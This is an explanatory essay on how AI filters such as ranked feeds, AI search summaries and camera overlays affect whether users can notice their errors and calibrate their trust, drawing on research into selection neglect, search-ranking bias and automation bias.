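# AI filters on perception and whether users can still notice their errors

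## What AI filters do and what calibration means

An AI filter is a system that selects, orders, rewrites or marks information before a person perceives it. Examples include a social media feed, the AI-written answer at the top of a search page, and glasses that label the shops in a street. The unfiltered source is the material the filter works on, such as the full article, the full list of results or the street itself. It is unfiltered only in relation to the AI filter, since even a full newspaper article is a reporter's selection of facts.

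Filters save people a lot of reading and looking, but they make mistakes. To rely on a filter sensibly, people need a rough idea of how often it makes mistakes and on what sort of material. But most people learn about a filter from its output, which contains those same mistakes.

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people rely on machines, defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". An autopilot controls a process, while an AI filter selects and transforms information and leaves the decision to a person. The filter's errors therefore have effects only through what that person believes or overlooks.

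### Ranking, summarising and overlaying

Ranking means putting items in order. Someone who opens Instagram sees a dozen posts out of all those the app could have shown, and is unlikely to see the one ranked five-hundredth. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, averaged 3.64 billion daily users across its apps in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). That count includes the messaging services WhatsApp and Messenger, so fewer people scroll through a ranked feed. Feeds also carry much of the news. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that social media and video networks had become the most widely used source of news, ahead of television and of news organisations' own sites and apps.

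Summarising means replacing one or more sources with a shorter text. For example, someone who searches Google for "can I freeze cooked rice" may see an AI Overview, a paragraph written by a language model, above the links. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) explain that search engines and feeds influenced which information people saw by ranking it, while language models also change the wording before anyone reads it.

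Summaries of this kind have a very large audience. Google's chief executive reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than 1 billion for AI Mode, a more conversational form of search (Pichai, *I/O 2026*, 2026). By July 2026, Google had merged the two into a single search experience (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). These are Google's own user counts and don't show how many people read the summaries, which surveys come closer to measuring. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they read the summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure. Across the six countries in Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 54% of people had seen an AI-generated search answer in the previous week.

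How often users see an AI summary depends on how they phrase their searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries through Google in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries, but for 64.7% of those worded as questions. Far fewer people deliberately go to a chatbot for news. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents did so weekly, and about a third of those users asked for summaries.

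Overlaying means adding text, marks or images (an overlay) to a person's view of the physical scene. A traveller who holds a phone over a Japanese menu and reads English words in place of the Japanese is using an overlay. Figures for this kind of filter are much scarcer. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports the nearest one, that one in five interactions with Gemini Live, the company's spoken assistant, goes beyond voice to a live camera feed or a shared screen. This figure counts interactions rather than people, and an assistant can talk about a camera picture without drawing anything on it. Google has also announced glasses with a built-in display, though Pichai said that an audio-only version would go on sale first.

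One product can combine these operations. Google's software picks the pages that a language model then uses to write an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query. A reader who checks an Overview against the links below it may therefore be comparing it with pages the model didn't use.

### Calibration and discrimination

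Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a person reads 50 claims and is 80% sure of each. If 40 of them are true, the person is well calibrated. If only 30 are true, accuracy is 60% and the person is overconfident by 20 percentage points:

overconfidence = average confidence − share correct = 80% − 60% = 20 points

Calibration is a property of a set of judgements, not of a single one, and luck can distort the results of a small set. A perfectly calibrated person who is 80% sure of each of 50 unrelated claims will be right about 40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a score of 38 or 43 is little evidence of poor calibration. Such a person would score 30 or lower less than once in a thousand times.

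The average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose someone is 100% sure of 25 claims and 60% sure of another 25, and 20 claims in each group are true. Average confidence is 80% and 40 of the 50 claims are true, so the formula gives an overconfidence of zero. Yet this person was 20 points overconfident about the first group and 20 points underconfident about the second. A careful measurement therefore compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence.

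Discrimination is the ability to be more confident in what is right than in what is wrong, whatever the average confidence. The person who gave 80% to all 50 claims has none. If 40 of the claims are true, that person is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from the ratings which 10 are false. Another reader might give 95% to 25 claims, of which 24 are true, and 65% to the other 25, of which 16 are true. This reader also has 40 true claims out of 50 and is about as well calibrated, but can tell which claims are more likely to be false.

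A reader can be badly calibrated and still discriminate between more and less reliable claims. If only 20 of the 95% claims and 10 of the 65% claims had been true, the same reader would have been overconfident by 20 points on average but would still have known which half to check first. This matters because people who use a filter don't have time to check everything.

### Confidence in the world, in the filter and in oneself

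A user of a filter holds beliefs about the world (whether a claim is true), about the filter (how often it is right) and about their own knowledge (what they could have answered without it). A user can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another.

A woman might think her summarising tool is wrong half the time when it is wrong one time in ten. If she always opens the original article as a result, she loses time, but her beliefs about the news end up well calibrated even though her opinion of the tool is badly off.

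A student asks the same tool 100 questions and is 90% confident in each answer, and 90 of the answers are right. He is calibrated about the world and about the tool. He then estimates that he could now answer 70 of the questions without the tool, but on a test he gets only 30 right. He has overestimated his own knowledge, and he can't discover this until he has to work without the tool.

A person can also judge a filter's items correctly and still draw a false conclusion about the world. For example, a man rightly believes that about 95% of the stories in his news feed are accurate. Most of them are about burglaries, because he tends to click on those. He becomes nearly certain that burglary is rising in his city, when it is actually falling. He has treated the stories he was shown as a fair sample of what happens there, an error known as selection neglect.

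Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is. Lee and See set out the idea for automation in general. In their account, trust is well calibrated when it corresponds to what the system can do, while overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. They also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Workload, time pressure or self-confidence can lead people to rely on a system more or less than they trust it. A tired reader may accept a summary that she does not much trust because the article is long.

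Two more terms from Lee and See are useful for filters. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and is closely related to discrimination. With poor resolution, a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions or moments instead of to the system as a whole. The man with the burglary stories lacked specificity. He had one level of trust for the whole feed, which was right for the accuracy of single stories but wrong for the feed's coverage.

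### Filter omission and filter commission

A filter omission is something relevant that the filter leaves out or ranks too low for anyone to see. A filter commission is something false or slanted that the filter adds. Suppose an article reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial that excluded people over 65. A summary that leaves out the age limit has a filter omission, while one that says the drug worked "in adults of all ages" contains a filter commission. Ranking errors are mostly omissions, since rankings don't add text. Overlays can produce both kinds of error, sometimes with a single label, such as one that gives a building the wrong name and covers the sign showing the right one.

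Filters are meant to leave things out, so an omission is an error only if the missing thing was relevant, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Omissions also take more work to check. A reader can test a suspicious sentence in a summary by searching the source for that sentence's subject, but has to go through the whole source to find out whether the summary left out something important, which is the work the summary was meant to save. The time and effort needed to check a filter's output against the unfiltered source is its verification cost.

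Other researchers use "omission" differently. In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, an "omission error" is a user's failure to act because an automated aid stayed silent. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a plausible example. Lee and See recount that its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. A filter omission, by contrast, is a fault in the system's output, regardless of what the user does. Xu and colleagues use "omission" for a claim in an AI Overview that the cited page does not address. Such a claim adds something the source lacks, so if it is false, it is a filter commission.

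### The argument that users cannot notice

The case for pessimism about AI filters runs in four steps.

1. To notice a filter's error, a user needs either a clue in the filter's output or a comparison with the unfiltered source.
2. Fluent output gives few clues.
3. Filters make comparison rarer.
4. So users' trust cannot follow the filter's true error rate.

A clue, in premise 1, is anything in the output that looks wrong to the reader, such as a contradiction between two sentences, an absurd number, or a clash with something the reader already knows. Clues therefore depend on the reader as well as the text. A pharmacist will notice a wrong dose that other readers miss. Comparison also includes finding out later, as when a search answer gives a shop's opening hours and the shop turns out to be shut. Many beliefs are never tested this way, so someone who gets a wrong idea about a foreign election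 from a summary may believe it for years.

Premise 2 is based on the fact that a language model writes false sentences in the same grammatical, even-toned prose as true ones. For omissions, the premise is true almost by definition, because a missing paragraph leaves no mark on those that remain. Some users may not know that there is a filter at all. Xu and colleagues point out that people choose to open a chatbot, whereas AI Overviews appear in ordinary searches, and many readers may not realise that a machine wrote the answer. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 13% of US adults were not sure how often they saw such summaries.

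Premise 3 follows from what filters are for. Xia and colleagues note that the makers of browser summarisers design them so that people need not read the full article, which leaves readers "little reason or means to identify inaccuracies". People's reports of their own habits are more mixed. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, about a third of those who saw AI search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. For chatbots, the Institute found that 4% of all respondents in 27 markets always or often clicked through to the original news, but only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so the 4% amounts to nearly half of those users. But Premise 3 requires only that comparison falls, and these surveys did not measure how often the same people would have read the sources without the filter.

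Let *e* be the share of a filter's answers that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that a user notices. The user then sees an error rate of *e* × *d*. If a filter is wrong 20% of the time and the user notices one in ten of its errors, the user sees an error rate of 2%. If another filter is wrong 4% of the time and the user notices half of its errors, the user also sees 2%. The two filters look equally good to the user, though the first is wrong five times as often.

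The same arithmetic applies when a filter improves. Suppose its makers first remove the errors that are easiest to notice. The true error rate falls from 20% to 10%, while the share of errors that users notice falls from a half to a tenth. The error rate users see therefore drops from 10% to 1%. Users who base their trust on the errors they see will think the filter has improved tenfold, when its true error rate has only halved.

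This also shows that the conclusion is too strong. Missing most errors does not by itself make calibration impossible, because a user who knew *d* could divide the error rate they notice by *d* to recover the true rate. Calibration is difficult because *d* is unknown and changes with the topic, the filter and the reader. Users can still estimate the true rate by thoroughly checking a random sample of answers against their sources. If they check 30 and find 6 wrong, their rough estimate is 20%, however few errors they notice on an ordinary day.

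Trust can also rest on information other than the errors users notice. Lee and See list three kinds: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They add reputation, which can reach people who have never used the system. The four-step argument is about performance that users observe themselves. They could learn about performance they cannot observe from a published audit, and a good account of the process could at least help them see where to be careful. Users of AI Overviews get only part of such an account. According to Xu and colleagues, Google describes in broad terms when it withholds an Overview but does not publish the criteria. The "cannot" in the argument's conclusion therefore holds for people who neither test a filter deliberately nor hear from anyone who has.

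## What a filter ranks low or leaves out

Deliberate testing matters most for filter omissions, since they usually leave no mark on the output, however carefully someone reads it.

### Why the output cannot give the omission rate

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take a new migraine drug and asks a filter for patients' reports. The filter shows only reports that the drug worked, because most users click on those, and she sees eight. Her screen would look the same whether those were the only reports patients had written or the filter had left out 32 others saying that the drug did nothing.

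Whatever method she uses to estimate the omission rate from the screen, it must give the same answer in both cases. An answer of 0% is 80 points too low if there are 40 reports. The safest answer is 40%, which is wrong by 40 points either way. Many other cases fit the screen as well. If the filter has hidden *k* unfavourable reports, then

omission rate = *k* / (8 + *k*)

so the same eight reports are compatible with an omission rate of 50% (*k* = 8), 90% (*k* = 72) or almost anything else. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified, meaning that the available data could not settle its value however well someone analysed them. More output of the same kind doesn't help. If she looks up a hundred drugs, she will have a hundred screens with the same problem.

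This identification argument assumes that she knows nothing except what the filter shows her. She can tell the cases apart if she has information from elsewhere, such as a line reading "8 of 40 reports" or a description of the filter's rule. Background knowledge also helps, since a neurologist who knows that no migraine drug works for everyone would be suspicious of eight successes out of eight. Sometimes the output itself contains a trace of what is missing, such as an angry reply to a post that isn't there. But ordinary users often have little of this information. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski) points out that people who use a search engine can judge the quality of its results only by the results they see.

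### How many spot checks a user needs

For a user who can check random items against the unfiltered source, the practical question is how many checks are enough. If a share *e* of items are errors, one check misses them with probability 1 − *e*, and *n* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. Therefore

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, the number of checks comes to roughly 3 divided by the error rate.

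| True error rate | Checks for a 95% chance of finding an error | Time at two minutes a check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | about half an hour |
| 10% | 29 | about an hour |
| 5% | 59 | about two hours |
| 1% | 299 | about ten hours |

Users can therefore expose a very bad filter quickly, but exposing a fairly good one takes more time than most people would spend. Finding one error is also much easier than measuring the error rate. A user would need about 1,800 checks to estimate an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A run of 59 checks without an error would be unlikely if the error rate were 5% or more, but it doesn't prove that the filter makes no errors.

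The formula also holds only if the user recognises every error in what she checks. If she recognises only half of them, she needs 119 checks instead of 59 at a 5% error rate. When the company updates the filter, her old results may no longer apply.

To find omissions, the user has to sample the unfiltered source, where they can be very easy to find even if they leave no mark on the output. The woman with migraine could check all eight reports on her screen and find every one genuine, yet still not know that the filter had hidden others. If there are 40 reports in total and she could draw two of them at random, she would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that the filter had hidden.

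Users often lack the access they would need to check what a filter ranked low or left out. A reader can open the article behind a summary, but a social media user usually can't draw a random post from everything the feed might have shown. Scrolling further doesn't give a random sample either, because it shows the posts the filter ranked next. Some platforms offer a feed in date order, which is closer to a random sample.

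### Selection neglect

Even when people have enough information to work out what is missing, many of them don't use it. This is selection neglect, the error made by the man with the burglary stories. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) describes an experiment that measured this error under conditions that made it easy to avoid. Participants knew exactly what rule the filter followed.

A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed. Participants earned more money the closer they came to the average of the six. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed more of the numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. For example, after a guess of "above", it showed every remaining number over 100 and added lower ones only if needed to reach a minimum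 of three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers both had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the hidden ones. Their median answer was 110, compared with 120 for the 74 people who had to infer the hidden numbers.

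Enke put the answers on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the hidden numbers and 1 means ignoring them. The 74 people averaged 0.49 over eight rounds, but few consistently corrected by half. Enke classified 224 participants from this group and two variants of it. About a third corrected fully or nearly fully, and 51 ignored the hidden numbers. Most of the others gave answers that varied a lot from round to round.

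Difficulty with the arithmetic explains only part of this. When Enke asked directly what ten numbers would average if all were above 100, or all below, almost 80% of participants gave the right answer. Many of them seem not to have thought of the hidden numbers. A short hint to pay attention to those numbers cut the median score from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30.

Feedback helped much less than the hint. Some participants first played six practice rounds and learned the true averages as they went along, but they still neglected the hidden numbers about as much as the others. This suggests that people may not learn much about a filter from occasionally finding out that it misled them, though six rounds is little practice. A participant whose estimate was too high could easily blame an unlucky draw.

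Enke connects these results to the work of the psychologists Klaus Fiedler and Peter Juslin, who describe people as "naive intuitive statisticians" who summarise the sample in front of them reasonably well but tend to assume that it is unbiased. A traveller might read 50 hotel reviews and form an accurate impression of their average, without asking which guests bother to write reviews. The control group's near-perfect answers fit this description, as do the results of another of Enke's variants, in which the computer hid numbers at random instead of choosing them to fit the guess. Participants knew that the hidden numbers averaged 100, but many still based their estimates only on the visible ones.

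People do sometimes discount for missing information, and Enke's experiments give some idea of when. The hint worked because it reminded people that something was missing, and simplifying the problem helped too. In two further versions, every hidden number was 70 whenever the participant had guessed "above", so the correction was equally easy in both. In one version every visible number was 130, and in the other the visible numbers were awkward values such as 104, 114 and 148. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 lower on Enke's scale in the version with the 130s, and the median answer there corrected fully. People apparently have less attention left for missing information when they are busy making sense of what is on the screen, as they are when scrolling through a feed of unrelated posts.

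In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where players could learn from other people's outcomes. Players did not adequately account for the outcomes they couldn't see, and the bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. This is probably because sophisticated investors turn down more bad projects, so the visible outcomes make projects in general look better than they are. If the same holds for filters, a feed that gets better at choosing what its users like could also mislead them more about what it leaves out.

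Enke's participants knew the filter's rule and could work out that a hidden number was about 70. Correcting for a real feed is harder, because a user who follows the advice to think about missing posts still doesn't know how many there are or which way they lean. Thinking about what is missing corrects selection neglect only if the person has other information to draw on, which is the point of the identification argument. But familiar situations may prompt more suspicion than abstract numbers do. Many people who read a hotel's own website presumably expect it to leave out complaints.

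### Low-ranked search results

Few people will see a page that a search engine ranks fortieth, even though it is still in the results. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, cite an analysis of searches in February 2017 in which the top three results received 62.3% of clicks and the whole first page received 88.6%. Schultheiß and colleagues describe earlier research that found top-ranked results only slightly more relevant than results much further down, so the low-ranked pages may be nearly as good.

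Part of the reason could be that people trust the order. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tested this by giving college students ten search tasks and using an eye tracker to record where they looked. Some students saw Google's results in the original order, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw all ten reversed. They strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant. Students who saw reordered results looked harder at the page but were still less successful.

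Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Position again had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. Students with the reversed page spent an average of 37.6 seconds on it, compared with 16.5 seconds for those with the normal page. The experiment can't show that people had become more critical since 2007, because each group had only about eight students and the tasks were new ones about Hamburg and Germany. It does give some evidence that users don't simply accept whatever comes first.

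Clicking on the top result doesn't necessarily show trust, either. Saving effort is another plausible explanation, since someone who reads down the page and stops at the first acceptable link will mostly click near the top, whatever she thinks of Google. According to *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), earlier studies that linked rank to clicks, including Pan and colleagues' study, had not directly tested whether trust was the cause. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) placed the result that people needed at different positions on the first page. When it was low, people searched for longer and found it less often, although they could have read the whole page.

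In all these experiments, participants had a definite task, such as finding the homepage of a zoo. When the ranking is bad, a user with such a task has a clue, because she can tell that she hasn't found the page yet. A voter who looks up two candidates isn't looking for a specific page. If the ranking favours one candidate, the voter may finish the search satisfied but with a one-sided view of the two.

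### Biased rankings and bias alerts

In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased search results could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. They named this the search engine manipulation effect. Participants read short biographies of two candidates, said whom they would vote for, used a mock search engine and were then asked again. The search results favoured one candidate, the other or neither. One experiment included more than 2,000 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election.

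Few participants showed signs of noticing the bias. Communications of the ACM reported that between zero and 25% of participants said they had detected it, depending on the experiment. Epstein wrote in ProMarket that 99.5% of the Indian voters showed no awareness of it. The researchers had deliberately disguised the bias in some versions, which partly explains the lowest detection rates.

In the 2017 follow-up, Epstein and colleagues tested whether a warning would help. They recruited 3,600 people online, most of them in the United States, and asked them about the 2015 British election, in which David Cameron faced Ed Miliband. Everyone had access to the same 30 real web pages, spread over five pages of results. For two groups, the researchers ranked the pages from most favourable to one candidate to most favourable to the other. For a neutral group, they alternated between pages favouring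 each candidate. Participants had up to 15 minutes to read.

Some participants also saw a banner warning that the current page of results favoured a named candidate. Others saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate that result favoured. The table gives the increase in the number of people who chose the favoured candidate and the share of participants who showed awareness of the bias.

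| Alert | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | Share who showed awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 21.5% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 23.4% |

The alerts clearly weakened the effect, and adding labels to the banner weakened it further, but only the alternating order prevented it completely. With labels, participants spent more time and clicks on the results from the sixteenth onwards, where the pages began to favour the other candidate. Those pages were already available a few clicks away, and the labels made them easier to find.

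Epstein and colleagues call their awareness figures a lower bound. To avoid suggesting an answer, they asked participants whether anything about the search results had bothered them, and counted people as aware only if they said yes and then used a word such as "biased" or "slanted". Results from the alert groups suggest that true awareness was much higher. In those groups, a banner at the top of the screen said that the results were biased, yet only about a fifth of people counted as aware. It is more likely that many read the banner and weren't bothered than that four-fifths missed it.

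Noticing the bias did not always protect people. Without the alert banner, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 67.9% among participants who showed awareness of the bias and by 36.8% among the rest. With the banner, the aware group shifted less than the others (16.7% against 23.6%). Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all*, suggest that people may have too much faith in computer output. Another possible explanation is selection neglect. A person who notices that most results praise Cameron may conclude that most of the web does too, and so think better of him. The banner told people that the slant came from the ranking.

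An increase of 39% means that the favoured candidate had 39% more votes after the search than before it, not that 39% of participants changed their minds. Epstein and Li give the raw numbers for a similar experiment on opinions about AI. Of 246 people who saw biased results, 124 held the favoured opinion before the search and 155 did afterwards. That is an increase of 25.0%, but the net gain of 31 people is 12.6% of the participants, which is still a considerable change for a single search.

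The experiments also differ from ordinary searching in ways that probably make the effect larger. In the 2017 study, participants couldn't type their own queries or use any other source. Most were Americans with no vote in the election, and on average they rated their familiarity with Miliband at 2.8 out of 10. They stated their preferences straight after reading, so the study didn't measure how long the change lasted. The results ran in strict order from one extreme to the other, which is more lopsided than many real searches. A British voter who already favoured a party, read a newspaper and discussed politics with relatives would have much more to weigh against one biased page.

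The Indian experiment answers part of this criticism, since its participants were real voters during a real election. People also search repeatedly, and *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, from Epstein's group, argues that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts. Epstein and Li also found effects on views about fracking and whether people are born gay, among participants without strong views on these topics. But the same research group ran most of these studies, which show what a biased ranking could do to undecided people and don't measure how biased Google's rankings are.

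The share of people who notice bias seems to depend heavily on the experiment's set-up. In Epstein and Li's AI experiment, 38.2% of those who saw biased results noticed the bias, compared with 8.1% in the 2017 study without alerts, although neither disguised it. No single figure from these experiments can serve as an estimate of how often users notice biased rankings in daily life.

### Feeds that change without users noticing

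Search engine users know that they are looking at a selection, but early research on Facebook, including a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, found that many users didn't know this about their feeds. Reviewing such work in 2017, Epstein and colleagues wrote that most people appeared entirely unaware that Facebook ranked the posts they saw. Someone who thinks the feed shows everything may assume that a friend who doesn't appear in it hasn't posted. This evidence comes from small studies done about a decade ago, so it doesn't show how many people are unaware today. Even users who know that a feed is ranked can't tell from that which posts are missing.

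A newer experiment changed people's feeds while they used them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts for hostility to the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence.

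For the first three days the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their usual order. In the group shown fewer hostile posts, it moved down an average of 85 posts per person per day (median 22), and people saw 91% less hostile content than the control group. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that they had removed nothing, so the posts were still there for anyone who scrolled far enough.

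Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience on X. Of all participants, 74.2% said they had noticed no impact, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. The 74.2% includes the control groups, for whom "no impact" was roughly the right answer, so it isn't the share of people who missed a real change. But the researchers found no reports of effects that matched the participant's group. The participants knew they were in a study and had installed the extension themselves. An ordinary user gets no notice when a platform adjusts its ranking, and has less reason to look for a change.

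The new order did affect how participants felt about the other party. On a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), their feelings were 2.11 points warmer than the control group's after a week with fewer hostile posts, and 2.48 points colder after a week with more. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. They measured the effect only a day after the experiment ended, so it may have faded since.

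Piccardi and colleagues found a change in participants' feelings, which isn't an error of belief, and they didn't ask participants to estimate anything that could be right or wrong. The study is still relevant to calibration because participants didn't detect a large change in the selection of posts, even with three days of the old feed for comparison. This is probably because a feed is different every time anyone opens it. A user who sees fewer angry posts on Thursday than on Monday can suppose that people have calmed down, and nothing in the feed contradicts that.

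### When seeing the missing material is enough

The effect of showing people what a filter left out depends on why they lack that information. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear certain relevant voices, perhaps by accident, while people in an echo chamber have learned to distrust those voices. Nguyen argues that exposure to the missing voices can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber.

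A calculation with odds shows how the same evidence can have such different effects. The man with the burglary stories is 80% sure that burglary is rising in his city, or odds of 4 to 1. Then he sees police figures that show a fall.

- If he thinks the police are three times as likely to publish such figures when burglary is falling as when it is rising, his odds drop to 4 to 3, and his confidence to 57%.
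- If he thinks they would publish such figures whatever the truth, he learns nothing and stays at 80%.
- If he thinks they are twice as likely to publish reassuring figures when burglary is rising, his odds go up to 8 to 1, and his confidence to 89%.

He reasons correctly from his assumptions each time. In the last two cases, his beliefs about the police are the problem, and more police figures won't correct them.

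Enke's control group is a clear example of a burst bubble, because participants who saw stand-ins for the hidden numbers gave almost exactly the right estimates. They had no reason to distrust a computer that supplied random draws. In an earlier version of the experiment, Enke instead showed people the estimates of two other participants who had seen the same selected numbers, and most people kept their own estimates. Learning that somebody disagrees apparently does much less to correct people's estimates than seeing the missing evidence.

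Political experiments give less consistent results. Piccardi and colleagues review attempts to reduce polarization by changing feeds. Of two field experiments that showed people more content from the other side, one found that polarization fell and the other that it rose. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no evidence that like-minded sources or a feed in date order changed polarization. Nguyen's distinction could explain the mixed results, if some participants merely lacked the other side's views and others distrusted them. But the content also differed, and a thoughtful argument from an opponent may affect people differently from an insult. These studies also measured feelings towards opponents, which may not improve even when a person learns something true from them, such as the burglary rate.

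People can also miss information that is available to them. Everyone in the 2017 search experiment could reach the same 30 pages, but the ranking still shifted votes because people read mostly from the top. People can miss a link to "other perspectives" at the bottom of a feed for the same reason. Even if the reader who likes burglary stories sees one story about falling crime among fifty about break-ins, his sample is still badly skewed. A citywide burglary rate would help him more than a few extra stories because it also accounts for the homes that weren't burgled.

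To find out which condition someone is in, it helps to ask whose evidence they would believe before showing them any. The man might say he would believe burglary figures from the police, an insurance company or a national crime survey. If he names a source, showing him its figures is likely to be enough. If he rejects every source that his feed doesn't already show him, he first needs a reason to trust one of them. A filter can help create that distrust, for example by ranking posts that mock official statistics above the statistics themselves. If the filter has also left out the police figures, restoring them may then do little to change his mind.

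## Automation bias and why people stop checking

Like the participants in the search experiments, readers of summaries and chatbot answers can often reach the unfiltered source with a click or two but don't always do so. Long before language models existed, researchers studied why people stop checking machines, mostly by putting students and pilots in flight simulators.

### Complacency and automation bias

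In this research, complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to catch its faults. Automation bias means making a decision by following an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. A woman is complacent if she stops opening the articles behind her AI summaries because the last fifty summaries were fine. If she opens an article, sees a different figure and still repeats the summary's figure to a colleague, she shows automation bias. Many cases fit both definitions, such as accepting a wrong figure without checking the article.

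Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Participants had to keep a marker on a target, manage fuel tanks and monitor an automated system that dealt with engine faults, stepping in when it failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the failures, while the other group caught about four-fifths.

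When watching the engine was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. So they were able to spot the failures, but gave the engine too little attention when they had other work to do. People who read a search summary are usually doing something else too, such as planning a trip or writing an email. A filter's makers also want its reliability to be steady, the condition under which participants noticed the fewest failures.

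Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues did the founding work on automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and half had only the gauges. Students with the aid knew it was not perfect and the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, they followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

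Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a 1998 simulator study by the same group, they missed about half of the automation's failures. They also shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the other instruments showed no fire. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that hadn't been there. This is a problem for calibration as well as safety, because people who remember confirming evidence will feel justified in being more confident than the real evidence supports.

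Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Experts and novices were both susceptible, and neither simple practice nor working in a team reliably prevented the errors. Training that exposes people to failures seems more promising. Some people who followed wrong advice had looked at the information that contradicted it, apparently without taking it in. Premise 1 of the argument for pessimism is that a comparison with the unfiltered source can reveal an error, but the comparison can't do this if the reader's attention is elsewhere.

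### Why people miss rare errors

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

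Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons why people miss errors. Suppose each sentence in a summary feels more or less odd to a reader, and she objects when one feels odd enough. False sentences feel odder on average than true ones, but some true sentences feel odd and some false ones feel fine. Her sensitivity is how well these feelings separate false sentences from true ones, and her response criterion is how odd a sentence must feel before she objects. Objecting to a false sentence is a hit, and objecting to a true one is a false alarm.

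sensitivity: *d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher *c* means she needs more evidence before she objects. The table shows what happens if only her criterion changes.

| Reader | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
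|---|---|---|---|---|
| On her first day with the tool | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| After months of good summaries | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |

She now misses half of the false sentences instead of a sixth, though she can tell true from false as well as before.

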